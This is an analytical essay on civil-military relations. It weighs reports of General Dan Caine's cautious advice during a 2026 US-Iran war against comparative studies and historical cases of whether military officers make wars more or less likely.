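On 23 February 2026 Axios reported that Caine had stressed the risks of American casualties and a long entanglement. According to Newsmax's *Joint Chiefs Chair Warns of Prolonged Iran War* (2026), which relayed the story, two unnamed sources called him a "reluctant warrior" on Iran, although he had supported aggressive plans elsewhere. *Balancing act*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Cohen and Britzky published two days later, drew on interviews with ten current and former officials, most of them unnamed. Its sources said that in a White House meeting Caine could not predict what would follow if the United States overthrew Iran's government.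 One source thought he was "pulling punches" with Trump compared with what he told other officers, which his spokesman denied.

Trump contradicted the reports on the day Axios published. He wrote on social media that Caine would prefer not to see a war but thought it would be "something easily won". Caine's spokesman said only that the chairman presents options and risks confidentially and does not argue for one course. Trump's account and the reports conflict less than they seem to if "won" means destroying Iran's forces, because a general can think that would be easy and still expect a long war afterwards.

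The United States and Israel attacked Iran in late February. Gulf News' *Trump questions Hegseth, Caine after ‘rosy’ Iran war forecasts*, citing *The Atlantic*, reported that Caine and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, were among Trump's most publicly optimistic advisers in the first weeks. On 17 June Trump signed an initial agreement. It required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and allowed it to sell oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The agreement did not end the fighting, and by July American aircraft were striking Iran nightly.

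Caine and Vice President JD Vance raised concerns about escalating at a White House meeting on 24 July, according to unnamed sources in Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran, sources say* (2026), and the bombing appeared to pause. CNN reported in early August that Caine had also raised concerns about a plan for heavier strikes in late July and was now looking for an "off ramp". The fullest version of that report is on the video-game news site Attack of the Fanboy, in *Trump's top general reportedly believes the Iran war has reached a dead end*. Three unnamed sources said Caine thought escalation could backfire and airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims. He had held separate talks with Vance, the secretary of state and the head of the CIA to coordinate their views before they met the president.

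One source said that Trump had seemed ready to approve a "massive" operation, and that the only officers in favour were "elements of CENTCOM" (Central Command). A senior official said instead that Trump held off because allies in the region feared Iranian attacks on their energy industry. American stocks of important munitions were also running low. Caine's spokesman dismissed "anonymous, agenda-driven characterizations" of his private conversations.

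World Israel News' *Top US general pushes Trump to end Iran war* (2026) relayed CNN's report that Caine had told Trump the military "could absolutely wreck" Iran if ordered to. As with the remark about an easy win, he could say this honestly and still doubt that wrecking Iran would make its government give in, but a president who wanted to attack might hear only that the military could do it.

Many outlets repeated CNN's August story, but that adds no independent evidence. The sources may also have wanted to protect Caine's reputation once the war was going badly, and one of them thought Caine himself was trying to protect the military's position. The general picture is more believable because the reports of his doubts in February came out before the war, so hindsight cannot explain them. His public testimony to Congress in July that "airpower has its limits" also supports it.

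By the end of August, Trump had resumed strikes. *The Washington Post* reported that the commanders responsible for Europe, Asia and Latin America and the navy's top admiral had formally objected to keeping more than 50,000 troops on alert in the Middle East. Army and air force leaders supported the plan but warned that it carried significant risk, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Pentagon Officials Are Reportedly Divided Over Iran as Pressure Grows*, which relayed the story. The objecting officers were still expected to carry out the order.

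After a lull, preparations began for another attack. Myre (2026), in *After monthslong pause, U.S. could renew conflict with Iran after midterms*, reported on 30 October that a third aircraft carrier was on its way to the region. Hegseth had just removed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, who oversaw strategy and long-term planning for the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon mentioned a leak investigation but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sylvia's advice on Iran contributed to his removal. Hegseth had dismissed more than two dozen generals and admirals since taking office.

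At the start of November *The Atlantic* reported, drawing partly on two unnamed outside advisers, that Trump was looking for someone to blame for the length of the war and was asking allies about Hegseth and Caine. According to ynet's summary of the report, *Trump looks for a scapegoat as Iran war drags on*, the two men had just offered him strikes lasting hours, days or weeks. The White House said Trump had full confidence in both.

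The large attack had not come by early December. American forces hit a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November, and an official called the strike self-defence, according to International Business Times' *US Strikes Iran's Qeshm Island as Tehran Claims More Tanker Mine Hits*. On 4 December Iran was still insisting on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* also reports that the American blockade had turned back 163 vessels, and that Trump no longer thought he needed a deal. He did say new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

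### What Caine's caution counts against

If the reports are accurate, Caine's advice counts most heavily against the wartime optimism explanation. His private forecast was no more hopeful after six months of fighting, and he looked for a way out of a stalemate when Van Evera would expect him to favour prolonging it. His public optimism in the spring fits Van Evera's account, but it is weak evidence because a serving chairman can hardly tell reporters in the first weeks of a war that he expects it to fail.

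Caine's conduct is also evidence, though weaker, against applying the gambling-for-resurrection model to generals. He had a career to save, but his earlier warnings gave him some protection from blame, so the model would not predict much gambling from him. Trump is the better test because a victory before the congressional elections of 3 November could have helped his party, which gave him a reason to gamble, yet he held back from the largest attacks. The blockade let him keep up the pressure without escalating or admitting defeat, an option that the simple example leaves out.

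The all-or-nothing explanation is still possible. Trump was reluctant to send ground troops, and Caine doubted that bombing alone would work, much as Ridgway had in 1954. An officer who cannot have a large war and expects a small one to fail should want to leave. But there is no report that Caine asked for an invasion, and a shortage of munitions is a reason to avoid a large war as well as a small one. He may have thought that the war was a mistake in February and that expanding it would be worse.

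The split inside the military may matter more than any of these mechanisms. The only officers CNN's source described as favouring the massive strike were in the command fighting the war. The formal objections to the troop plan came mostly from commanders who were losing ships and aircraft to it. MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs divided in a similar way over Korea, and in 2006 the chiefs worried about what Iraq would leave them for other crises. An officer responsible for winning one war has more reason to ask for reinforcements than an officer who has to find them. Casey is the exception, a field commander who did not want the extra troops.

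## Does the pattern hold in other countries and without civilian control?

The American record cannot show whether officers are cautious by nature or because civilians can dismiss them, since American presidents have always had that power. Countries where officers govern, or where civilians control them weakly, offer a comparison. These countries tend to start more militarised disputes, but scholars disagree about whether the officers are the reason.

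Todd Sechser ran the first statistical test in *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?*, comparing states under military governance with states under civilian control. He found that military-governed states were significantly more likely to initiate disputes. If knowledge of war made soldiers cautious, their caution should have been most visible where they had the final say. Sechser suggests that officers' caution comes instead from fear of punishment, as in Feaver's theory.

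The result fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a count of disputes doesn't show what generals advised. States with strong civilian control might start fewer disputes because their generals fear dismissal, or because their civilian leaders must face voters. According to *A Controlled but not Restrained Military* (Levy, 2011), Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James also found in 2004 that a state is more likely to be in a dispute as its military gains influence. But a state can also be in a dispute because another state attacked it.

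### Dictatorships with and without generals in charge

Military dictatorships are easier to compare with civilian dictatorships than with democracies, since neither kind of dictator has to win a free election. Three well-known studies found military dictatorships more belligerent than civilian ones, but explained the difference in different ways. Brian Lai and Dan Slater argued that military rulers lack a party to keep them in power, so they start conflicts abroad to win support at home. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans pointed out that military dictators often face prison or death after losing office, which makes them reluctant to make concessions to a rival state. Jessica Weeks argued that officers' training leads them to see the status quo as threatening and force as effective.

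Kim (2016) argues in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* that all three may have mistaken the effect of dangerous neighbours for the effect of military rule. A disputed border produces clashes, and it also leads a country to build a large army, which can seize power. Kim found that governments run collectively by officers were two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals.

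He then examined which countries started disputes between 1946 and 2000, using nearly 850,000 observations, each covering one country's behaviour towards another in one year. He separated *juntas*, in which senior officers can restrain the ruler, from military *strongmen* such as Idi Amin in Uganda, who rule personally. He divided civilian dictatorships in the same way, into those run by a party and those run by one person. The table converts his main estimates into the odds of starting a dispute, with a democracy's odds set at 1.

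| Government | Ignoring rivalries | Allowing for rivalries | Also allowing for lasting differences between pairs of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Military strongman | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Party dictatorship | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Civilian personal dictator | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Monarchy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Juntas look more aggressive than party dictatorships only when estimates ignore rivalries. Civilians who rule personally start the most disputes in every estimate. Kim also found that military regimes' extra disputes were all about territory, which we would expect if disputed borders were the cause.

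But controlling for rivalries may remove part of the effect he is trying to measure. On one of his two lists, states count as rivals once they have had three militarised disputes over the same issues, so if generals start disputes, they also create rivals. The other list depends on which states leaders regarded as threatening enemies, and officers, as Huntington describes them, see threats everywhere. Kim acknowledges that military rulers may start rivalries themselves. When he controls only for territorial rivalries, juntas' odds of starting a dispute fall from 46 percent above those of party dictatorships to 26 percent above. The remaining gap could be due to chance or could be real.

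Comparisons within a country are more persuasive, because its borders usually stay the same when its government changes. Kim asked, in effect, whether a country like Argentina became more aggressive when it moved from civilian to military dictatorship, and again found no sign that military rule made a difference.

Kim's findings weaken the claim that military rule causes war, but they do not show that civilian control is irrelevant. A civilian dictator may have no voters, legislature or independent generals to restrain him. Sechser asked what happens when civilians can hold officers to account, and studying civilian dictatorships may not answer that question.

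### Why the studies disagree

The title of *Civil-Military Relations and Heterogeneity in Foreign Military Force*, by Jeffrey Pickering and Ghashia Kiyani, suggests one reason why findings across countries are mixed. A study that combines different kinds of foreign military force can hide opposite effects. For example, if officers are more willing than civilians to fight over a border but more wary of distant humanitarian missions, as the American survey would suggest, a study that counted both as "force" might find no difference between officers and civilians.

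Scholars also disagree about which governments are military. Siverson and Johnson (2016), in *Trigger-happy?*, compared two lists of leaders that use the same category names. For the years the lists share, Weeks placed 105 leaders in juntas and Lai and Slater placed 50, but they agreed on only 16. They agreed much more on which leaders were military, with 121 in common out of 165 on one list and 185 on the other. It is harder to tell whether a general rules alone or with colleagues, and several theories of military belligerence depend on the answer.

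Siverson and Johnson asked how quickly new leaders start their first dispute. General Leopoldo Galtieri took over Argentina's junta in December 1981, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, less than four months later. Among leaders who took office between 1946 and 1999, military rulers generally started disputes sooner than others, and the effect was largest for strongmen. Juntas on Lai and Slater's list showed no clear effect, perhaps because their members need time to agree. A general who takes power in a country with a hostile neighbour also inherits that country's quarrel, so Kim's objection may apply here too.

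Officers can also hold some posts in a government without running it. White (2021), in *Generals in the Cabinet*, counted the posts that officers held in cabinets and state councils, and tested three predictions. The first was that officers in government make conflict more likely because they favour force, and the second was that they make it less likely because they know the harm it does. The third was that conflict is more likely when officers and civilians share power, because the two groups compete and make poor decisions together. White found the strongest support for the third prediction.

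This suggests that adding a few generals to a civilian government could be more dangerous than their individual views would imply. In Japan, for example, the army and navy ministers had to be serving officers for much of the period before the Second World War, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Civilians who opposed the army's plans in China risked bringing down the government. The army and navy also competed with each other for money and influence.

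The number of officers in a cabinet can depend on past wars. White's earlier work notes that civilians largely replaced officers in Egypt's cabinet between the wars of 1967 and 1973, and that many senior officers accepted the change (described in *Conflict, Generations, and Long-term Change in Civil-Military Relations*, Political Violence at a Glance, 2017). His dissertation, *Crises and Crisis Generations*, found that major international crises generally led officers to withdraw from government to make the army fight better. In Kim's study, territorial rivalries instead brought officers to power. Both findings can be true, since a lasting threat may strengthen an army while a sudden defeat exposes its failings. But they make it hard to tell whether officers in government cause conflict or conflict changes who is in government.

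### Do leaders who have fought avoid war?

Horowitz and Stam compared individual leaders instead of governments. They argued that scholars on both sides of the debate about officers had treated all military service as alike. Training might make people comfortable with force, while combat might teach them the harm it does. If so, people who trained but never saw combat should be the most willing to fight. Their examples of such people are Kaiser Wilhelm II and George W. Bush.

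They matched the backgrounds of heads of state from 1875 to 2004 with disputes up to 2001. Their 2012 draft gives both the raw figures and estimates that allow for the country's power, its form of government, the leader's age and whether another state had recently challenged the country.

| Leader's background | Observed rate of starting disputes | Estimated yearly chance after these allowances |
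|---|---|---|
| No military service | 14% | 12% |
| Served and saw combat | 22% | 13% |
| Served without combat | 24% | 18% |
| Former rebel | 22% | 17% |

In the draft, military service without combat raised a leader's chance of starting a dispute by 55 percent, and having been a rebel raised it by 58 percent. Horowitz and Stam also found in their 2014 article that these two groups were the most likely to start disputes. Former rebels may differ from other leaders because rebelling is so dangerous that cautious people rarely do it, and because those who later govern have seen the gamble succeed.

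Before Horowitz and Stam controlled for power and political institutions, leaders who had seen combat were almost as likely to start disputes as those who had served without seeing it. With those controls, combat experience made little difference overall. Leaders who had never served were no more warlike than combat veterans. This counts against the popular idea that leaders who have never served are the most dangerous, though the idea might still be true of leaders' advisers.

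Combat had a different effect where civilian control was weak. Under military regimes between 1945 and 1999, leaders who had seen combat were about seven percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than leaders who had not served. Under other governments they were about five points less likely, though that difference could be due to chance. The same pattern appears in extreme autocracies, where combat added about eight points.

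Leaders who served in the military without fighting also seem to be dangerous mostly in extreme autocracies. Such service added about 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of starting a dispute in those states, but only about one point elsewhere. Wilhelm II may therefore be a better example of the finding than Bush.

Horowitz and Stam explain the results partly by who becomes leader. American voters chose Dwight Eisenhower as president, not the more aggressive generals MacArthur or LeMay. In a country where officers take power by force, the winner is likely to be someone who finds violence useful. In Sechser's explanation, weak control lets ordinary officers express views they would otherwise suppress. If so, restoring the threat of punishment should make them cautious again. But the same threat might only teach officers to wait if weak control promotes unusually aggressive ones.

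### Attacking first and wanting war

The European armies of 1914 are the usual evidence that officers lean towards attack. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), Jack Snyder studied the French, German and Russian general staffs, which all planned to attack at the start of a war even though modern weapons gave defenders large advantages. An attacking army can choose the time and place and follow its own plan instead of reacting. Offensive plans also help an army justify its size and independence. As Levy summarises him, Snyder thought this bias became worse when civilian control was weak and when armies used their doctrine to win arguments with civilians.

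The bias is not universal. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen expected armed forces between the world wars to favour offence for similar reasons, but he found that civilians could overrule them when the threat grew serious. In Britain, civilians pushed the air force towards fighter defences although many of its leaders preferred bombers. After losing more than a million men in the First World War, the French army planned to begin the next war on the defensive.

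An officer who wants to attack if there is a war does not necessarily want a war. Horowitz and Stam make this point about offensive doctrine in a footnote, but the two preferences can still lead to the same order. Suppose a general values peace at 0, a war in which his side strikes first at −4 and a war in which the enemy does at −10. If he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the enemy is about to attack, waiting is worth −3 on average, so he waits. At 50 percent, waiting is worth −5, so he advises an attack. If striking first brought no advantage, he would wait unless he was certain that the enemy would attack. Offensive plans can therefore lead to a war that neither army wanted, if each expects the other to attack.

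*Preventive war* follows similar arithmetic over a longer period. A state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, not because it expects an attack tomorrow. Suppose war would bring 4 units of losses today and 10 in five years. A general who thinks war is inevitable will want to fight now. A civilian who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of war will prefer to wait, because the expected loss from waiting is 3. Both dislike war and disagree only about whether diplomacy can avoid it.

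Scott Sagan argued in "The Perils of Proliferation" (1994) that officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war because they tend to think that war will come sooner or later, prefer offensive plans, and pay less attention to the harm a war would do at home and abroad and to its aftermath. His evidence includes American officers who wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it built a large nuclear arsenal. In September 1950 the air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Soviet atomic bases within a week if ordered to.

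Anderson's case supports part of Sechser's argument but complicates another part. Civilian control kept preventive war from becoming American policy, but the prospect of punishment had not stopped Anderson, a senior officer, from advocating it. Sagan worried that in new nuclear states, civilian control would be too weak to keep preventive war from becoming policy.

Before 1914, some officers not only planned attacks but urged their rulers to go to war. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told Wilhelm II that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Austria-Hungary's emperor dismissed his chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, in 1911 after Conrad pressed for war with Italy, but reinstated him a year later. Conrad then repeatedly pressed for war with Serbia. Dismissal is a weaker deterrent when officers can expect to be reinstated.

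### Can civilian control encourage war?

The Israeli scholar Yagil Levy argues that strong civilian control can make a government more willing to use force. He distinguishes control of the military, meaning civilians' power to limit what the army does, from control of *militarism*, meaning society's ability to question whether force is justified. Control of the military may be strong while control of militarism is weak. Levy does not equate control of militarism with pacifism, since an open debate can end in a decision to fight.

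Levy's main example is Israel. By the early 2000s, Israeli civilians had extended their control into areas the army had treated as its own business, including recruitment, the investigation of accidents and operations in the West Bank. Yet in July 2006, after Hezbollah captured two Israeli soldiers on the Lebanese border, the government decided on war within hours. Levy writes that no Israeli government had ever decided so quickly. In 1967, civilian leaders hesitated for about three weeks while generals pressed them to attack.

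*How Civilian Control May Breed the Use of Force* (2017) sets out when Levy expects this to happen. The country's civilian political culture must already be militaristic, and an external event must trigger the process. Civilian control then makes force seem more legitimate in several ways:

- A firmly controlled army appears to stand outside politics, so people treat its professional opinion as beyond dispute.
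- Civilian control makes the public less willing to sacrifice lives, so leaders inflate threats and set ambitious goals to persuade it.
- Control encourages a smaller, volunteer, high-technology force, which leaves most citizens with little at stake in how the government uses it.

Israel's 2006 decision to go to war in Lebanon is a fairly good example of civilians accepting professional military opinion without question. Israel's official inquiry, the Winograd Commission, found that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had decided hastily and without a detailed plan. It also criticised the chief of staff, Dan Halutz, for failing to tell ministers about doubts within the army. A less deferential cabinet might have discovered those doubts. But Halutz himself favoured a strong military response, so the case does not show civilians forcing a war on reluctant generals.

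Levy develops his theory more fully than he tests it. In his 2011 paper he set out to develop concepts, and in the 2017 article he used Israel, the United States and Russia to show that the argument is plausible. Testing the argument would require cases where civilian control grew and the use of force did not, such as Argentina. Its junta nearly went to war with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel in 1978, and the elected government that replaced it signed a treaty settling the dispute in 1984. Levy could reasonably reply that Argentina's civilians were not militaristic after the Falklands defeat. But scholars would then have to measure militarism before a crisis, because otherwise they could call any civilian government that goes to war militaristic.

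Levy and Sechser can both be right. Sechser found that states with strong civilian control start fewer disputes on average. Levy describes what more control might do in the minority of states that meet his conditions, and an effect limited to those states may not show up in an average.

### When nobody can dismiss the generals

These studies suggest that officers are cautious about starting wars when somebody who does not want a war can punish them for a failed one. Without that threat, there is little reason to expect the caution seen among officers in the United States. However, the evidence that military rule by itself causes more disputes is much weaker than Sechser's comparison suggests.

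Pakistan in 1999 shows what can happen when civilians govern in name but cannot punish their generals. Early that year Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, and the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, later disagreed about how much Sharif had known. India drove the troops back, and Sharif agreed under American pressure to withdraw. In October he tried to dismiss Musharraf, but the army removed Sharif instead. If Musharraf could expect the army to side with him, he had little to fear from a failed operation.

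When officers govern, other officers may be the only people able to restrain them. *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* finds that personal military dictators start conflicts more often than collective military governments, and attributes the difference to a junta's check on its leader. Kim finds little difference between the two, but estimates that civilian dictatorships run by one person start far more disputes than those run by a party. Whether anyone can overrule the leader may therefore matter more than whether the leader is a soldier. However, colleagues do not always restrain a leader. Galtieri's fellow commanders, for example, supported the invasion of the Falklands.

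Fear of losing power can also make a military ruler more dangerous. Debs and Goemans describe dictators who risk prison or death if they lose office for any reason, so a humiliating concession may frighten them as much as a defeat.

The threat of punishment restrains officers only if the person making it wants restraint. Levy notes that politicians who favour force may use the threat to push an army into a war it opposes. In October 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, dismissed his war minister, General Mohammed Sadek, who opposed a limited attack on Israel and wanted to wait until the army could retake all of Sinai. Sadek's objection was much like that of the American generals who wanted a large war or none. Sadat, a former officer who was now the political leader, replaced him with a general who accepted the limited plan, and Egypt attacked a year later.

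## How much does military advice change what leaders decide?

Military advice matters most when the president has not made up her mind and the country could safely stay out of the war. If she is set on fighting, her officers usually lose the argument. In Tier's count of American decisions, civilians got their way in 22 of their 26 disagreements with the military. But officers can influence her before they openly disagree, because she depends on them for information and wants their support.

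### What the president hears

The political scientist Graham Allison popularised the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit". On this view, diplomats recommend diplomacy and defence officials recommend force because each wants to advance their own department. Robert Schub tests the idea in *Informing the Leader*, using 61 crises in which American presidents from Eisenhower to Carter considered using force. He collected private memos and meeting transcripts and separated them by speaker, which gave him 5,404 statements by 176 people.

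To measure what advisers talked about, Schub labelled 475 short passages as military if they were about an enemy's weapons or troops, and as political if they were about its domestic politics or will to fight. A computer program then learned which words were typical of each kind. Suppose "attack" appears eight times per thousand words in military passages and twice in political ones. Each "attack" in a new text then multiplies the odds that the text is military by four, and the program combines the evidence from all the words. On labelled passages it had not learned from, the program matched Schub's label 88 percent of the time. A research assistant who labelled the same passages agreed with him on 82 percent.

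In the same crises, State Department officials talked mainly about political matters more than twice as often as Pentagon civilians and the Joint Chiefs, who did so in 21 percent of cases. After North Korea shot down an American spy plane in 1969, for example, defence officials compared air strikes with mining harbours, while diplomats discussed how the Soviet Union and North Korea would react.

Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". They made up 5.6 percent of what State Department officials said and 4.9 percent of what defence officials and the chiefs said. The gap is only seven words in a thousand, but it was wider when each group kept to its own subject.

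Civilian officials at the Pentagon and State Department hardly differed on whether to use force. They took similar positions in nearly half of the crises. Pentagon civilians wanted more aggressive action in 30 percent and State Department officials did in 25 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Schub left uniformed officers out of this comparison because combat experience and concern about casualties might affect their views. The result counts against Allison's argument, but it does not show that generals and civilians agree on when to use force.

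A president who relies mostly on officers may get a confident account of the fighting and hear little about what will follow it. When the United States intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the country, but a State Department official warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still uncertain. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush sidelined the State Department. When he saw how people in Basra received the troops, he reportedly asked, "why aren't they cheering?" Even a reluctant general can make a war look easier than it is if he answers only the military question. Schub's evidence covers what advisers told presidents, but not how far it changed their minds.

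### When generals speak in public

A president who wants a war also has to consider what her generals might say in public. *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013) used a survey of 5,500 Americans to measure how much senior officers' views affect support for using force abroad. According to CNAS (2013), the think tank that published the study, military opposition lowered support by seven percentage points, and military support raised it by three. The effect was strongest among Republicans.

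If half the public would otherwise support a mission, the generals' opposition would reduce that to 43 percent and their endorsement would raise it to 53 percent. A president could therefore lose her majority to their opposition when the public is evenly divided. But a mission that started with 65 percent support would still have 58 percent if the generals opposed it.

In further experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews, *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) again found that generals' opposition had a larger effect than their support. The generals' views affected public support mainly by changing whether people thought a mission was legitimate, and less by changing whether they thought it would succeed. This is surprising, since officers' expertise is in judging whether a mission can succeed. *Do Soldiers Get a Say* suggests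 a reason. In France, Israel, Britain and the United States, support for an operation depended on whether people believed that the soldiers themselves favoured it. People thought willing soldiers would fight better, but they also cared whether soldiers had agreed to the danger.

These experiments may overstate a general's influence in a real debate, where the president answers him and other officers may disagree. A change in public opinion also matters only if leaders respond to it, and earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions about whether they do. In *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) described an imaginary crisis to members of Israel's parliament and varied the information they gave about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it.

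A general can benefit from this effect without speaking publicly, because a president who expects him to object may change her plan to keep him quiet. Golby and colleagues worry that presidents will be tempted to collect endorsements from generals and draw the armed forces into party politics. They still want officers to speak, but would prefer measured advice at more frequent congressional hearings.

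### What a president pays for support

Saunders (2024) argues in *The Insiders' Game* that presidents deciding on war answer first to elites, meaning legislators, military leaders and senior officials. Voters can punish a president only at elections, but a general or senator can block the president's other policies, sabotage the current one or warn the public that something is wrong without waiting for one. The president can control what these elites know, or win them over with *side payments*, which are concessions on strategy, appointments or some unrelated policy. Bush's offer to enlarge the Army and the Marines looks like a side payment to the military chiefs who doubted the Iraq surge.

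President Obama's 2009 decision on Afghanistan shows that leaders can make large concessions to the military. He leaned towards Vice President Joe Biden's plan for a narrow campaign against terrorists, but sent 30,000 more troops to keep the Pentagon's support. In return, he made his senior advisers read the strategy and told them to object at once or support it wholeheartedly. They sat together in the front row when he announced it at the West Point military academy.

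Burrows, reviewing the book in *Elizabeth Saunders’ “The Insiders’ Game”* (Karlin and Burrows, 2026), finds Obama's compromise with the generals over Afghanistan puzzling. Obama's party controlled Congress and for a time had enough senators to pass his health reform without Republican votes, so he may not have needed to give way. Saunders argues that he wanted to keep his team together, and especially to keep Robert Gates, the defence secretary he had retained from the Bush administration. It is also hard to tell whether Obama made a concession at all, since he may have come to believe that 30,000 troops was the right number.

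Saunders argues that such bargaining makes the United States more likely to fight, even when few of the people involved are eager for war. Dovish presidents fear looking weak, so they appoint hawks, who can then demand more force. Dovish presidents also tend to have ambitious domestic plans, and may prefer a small war to a political fight over staying out. A hawkish president can win over doves with small concessions, such as asking Congress or the United Nations for authorisation. A dovish president who wants approval for staying out must get it from well-known hawks, who have little reason to give it.

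In what Elizabeth Saunders calls the *dove's curse*, a dovish president gets stuck in a war and fights just hard enough not to lose. In the *hawk's misadventure*, a hawkish president meets too little resistance and starts an unwise war. The hawkish bias she describes does not always lead to war, and she called it "a thumb on the scale" at a book launch recorded in Brookings' *The Insiders' Game* (2024).

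Whether generals add to this bias depends on what they want. If they doubt a mission, a president who would rather stay out gets their valuable approval without making concessions, while one who wants to fight has to offer them something in return. If they want more troops, as in Afghanistan, it is the president who wants restraint who has to make concessions.

Generals held Ronald Reagan back during his intervention in Lebanon. In 1982 he sent Marines into the country's civil war, and American officials expected them to stay a few weeks. The State Department and the White House came to want to do more to support the Lebanese government, but Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs resisted. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, Weinberger apparently failed to carry out Reagan's order to loosen the rules on using force. Reagan withdrew the Marines in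 early 1984.

Karlin, who has worked for six defence secretaries, credits the military advisers' caution with helping the United States to cut its losses. But their caution limited the mission only after failing to prevent it, and Weinberger, a civilian, deserves part of the credit.

### Powell and Bosnia

Colin Powell's resistance to intervention in Bosnia is probably the best-known case of open dissent by an American officer since MacArthur. War broke out there in 1992, and Bosnian Serb forces besieged the capital, Sarajevo. That August Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, Powell's assistant, told senators that stopping the fighting might take 400,000 troops. In late September Powell rejected limited air strikes in an interview with *The New York Times*. When the newspaper criticised him, he replied on 8 October with an article titled "Why Generals Get Nervous". The presidential election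 was less than a month away, and Bill Clinton, the challenger, had called for firmer action in Bosnia.

Tier counts Bosnia in 1992 as a dispute that officers won, but President George H. W. Bush was also reluctant to intervene. Powell was therefore strengthening the president's existing view and making it harder for the next president to take a different one.

Officers may also have supported intervention in Somalia to keep American troops out of Bosnia. Saunders cites research by Jon Western on Somalia, where famine and civil war had led to calls for American troops. For months the military insisted that Somalia would be a major challenge. It changed its position only after Clinton had won the election and seemed likely to intervene in Bosnia. Officers then presented Somalia as the more feasible mission, and Bush sent troops there with Powell's support. The officers could also have had honest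 reasons to reconsider, because militias were blocking food deliveries that autumn.

Powell went on arguing against limited bombing after Clinton took office. At one meeting Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, asked him what the point was of having such a superb military if the country couldn't use it. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he thought he would have an aneurysm. In May 1993 Clinton proposed to let the Bosnian government buy arms and to bomb Serb forces in the meantime. He dropped the plan after European allies objected that the Serbs could take revenge on their peacekeepers in Bosnia.

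Powell's retirement at the end of September 1993 offers a rough test of his influence. If he had been the main obstacle to intervention in Bosnia, the United States would probably have intervened soon afterwards. But apart from a few small air strikes, it waited almost two more years. The test is imperfect because other officers shared his doubts, and American deaths in Mogadishu days after he retired made Clinton more wary of such missions. Still, the long delay and the allies' objections suggest that Powell was only one of several obstacles.

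NATO began a heavy bombing campaign on 30 August 1995, after Bosnian Serb forces massacred about 8,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The bombing, along with Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives, helped produce a peace agreement that November. The intervention required far less American force than McCaffrey had estimated. But bombing might not have worked in 1992, when the Serbs were winning and no strong army was advancing against them.

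### How leaders get round their generals

Presidents can try to choose senior officers who agree with them, but this does not guarantee agreement. After the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, Kennedy brought General Maxwell Taylor out of retirement to advise him and later made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs. During the Cuban missile crisis, Taylor was the only serving officer in the small group that advised Kennedy day by day. In February 2025, President Trump dismissed the chairman, General Charles Q. Brown, and chose Dan Caine, a retired officer, to replace him. Even so, Caine reportedly warned Trump about Iran.

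Schub thinks this power is partly beneficial, since an adviser who could lose his job for misleading the president has a reason to tell the truth. But the threat of punishment can silence advisers. *Informing the Leader* excludes the harshest personal dictatorships from its conclusions for this reason, and gives the example of Saddam Hussein, whom nobody dared to contradict before the Iraq War.

An adviser may also stop objecting after being overruled once. Powell warned George W. Bush against war with Iraq in 2002, but Bush did not change course. When Bush asked for his endorsement in January 2003, Powell gave it, and his reputation helped win support for the war.

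Some presidents do the opposite and hand decisions to officers. *Erosion by Deference*, a study of why they do so, defines deference as giving current or recently retired officers policy tasks that civilians usually perform. It proposes three motives:

- The leader wants to share in the military's popularity.
- The leader wants somebody else to take responsibility for a costly decision.
- The leader wants to calm a quarrel with the armed forces.

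In his first term Trump appointed several retired generals to senior posts and called them "my generals". His press secretary told reporters it was "highly inappropriate" to get into a debate with a four-star Marine general. In 2017 Trump let Jim Mattis, his defence secretary and a retired general, set troop levels in Afghanistan. After a commando died in a raid in Yemen that Trump had approved, Trump said of his generals that "they lost Ryan".

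Deference to officers can make them look more influential than they are. *Erosion by Deference* lists some agreement between civilians and officers as one of the conditions that encourage deference. A president who has already decided to attack may put a general in front of the cameras because he agrees with her, and he changes only how the public sees the decision. But if voters get used to treating generals as the authority on war, the next president will find it harder to overrule them.

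### Which wars can officers stop?

Whether a general's warning stops a president from attacking depends on what she already believed and how much she trusts his estimate. Suppose she will attack if she thinks the chance of success is above 50 percent, and she gives the general's estimate the same weight as her own. He tells her 30 percent. If she started at 60 percent, she ends at 45 and does not attack. If she started at 80, she ends at 55 and attacks. If she suspects him of exaggerating and gives his estimate only a quarter of the weight, a starting belief of 60 percent falls only to 52.5, so she attacks.

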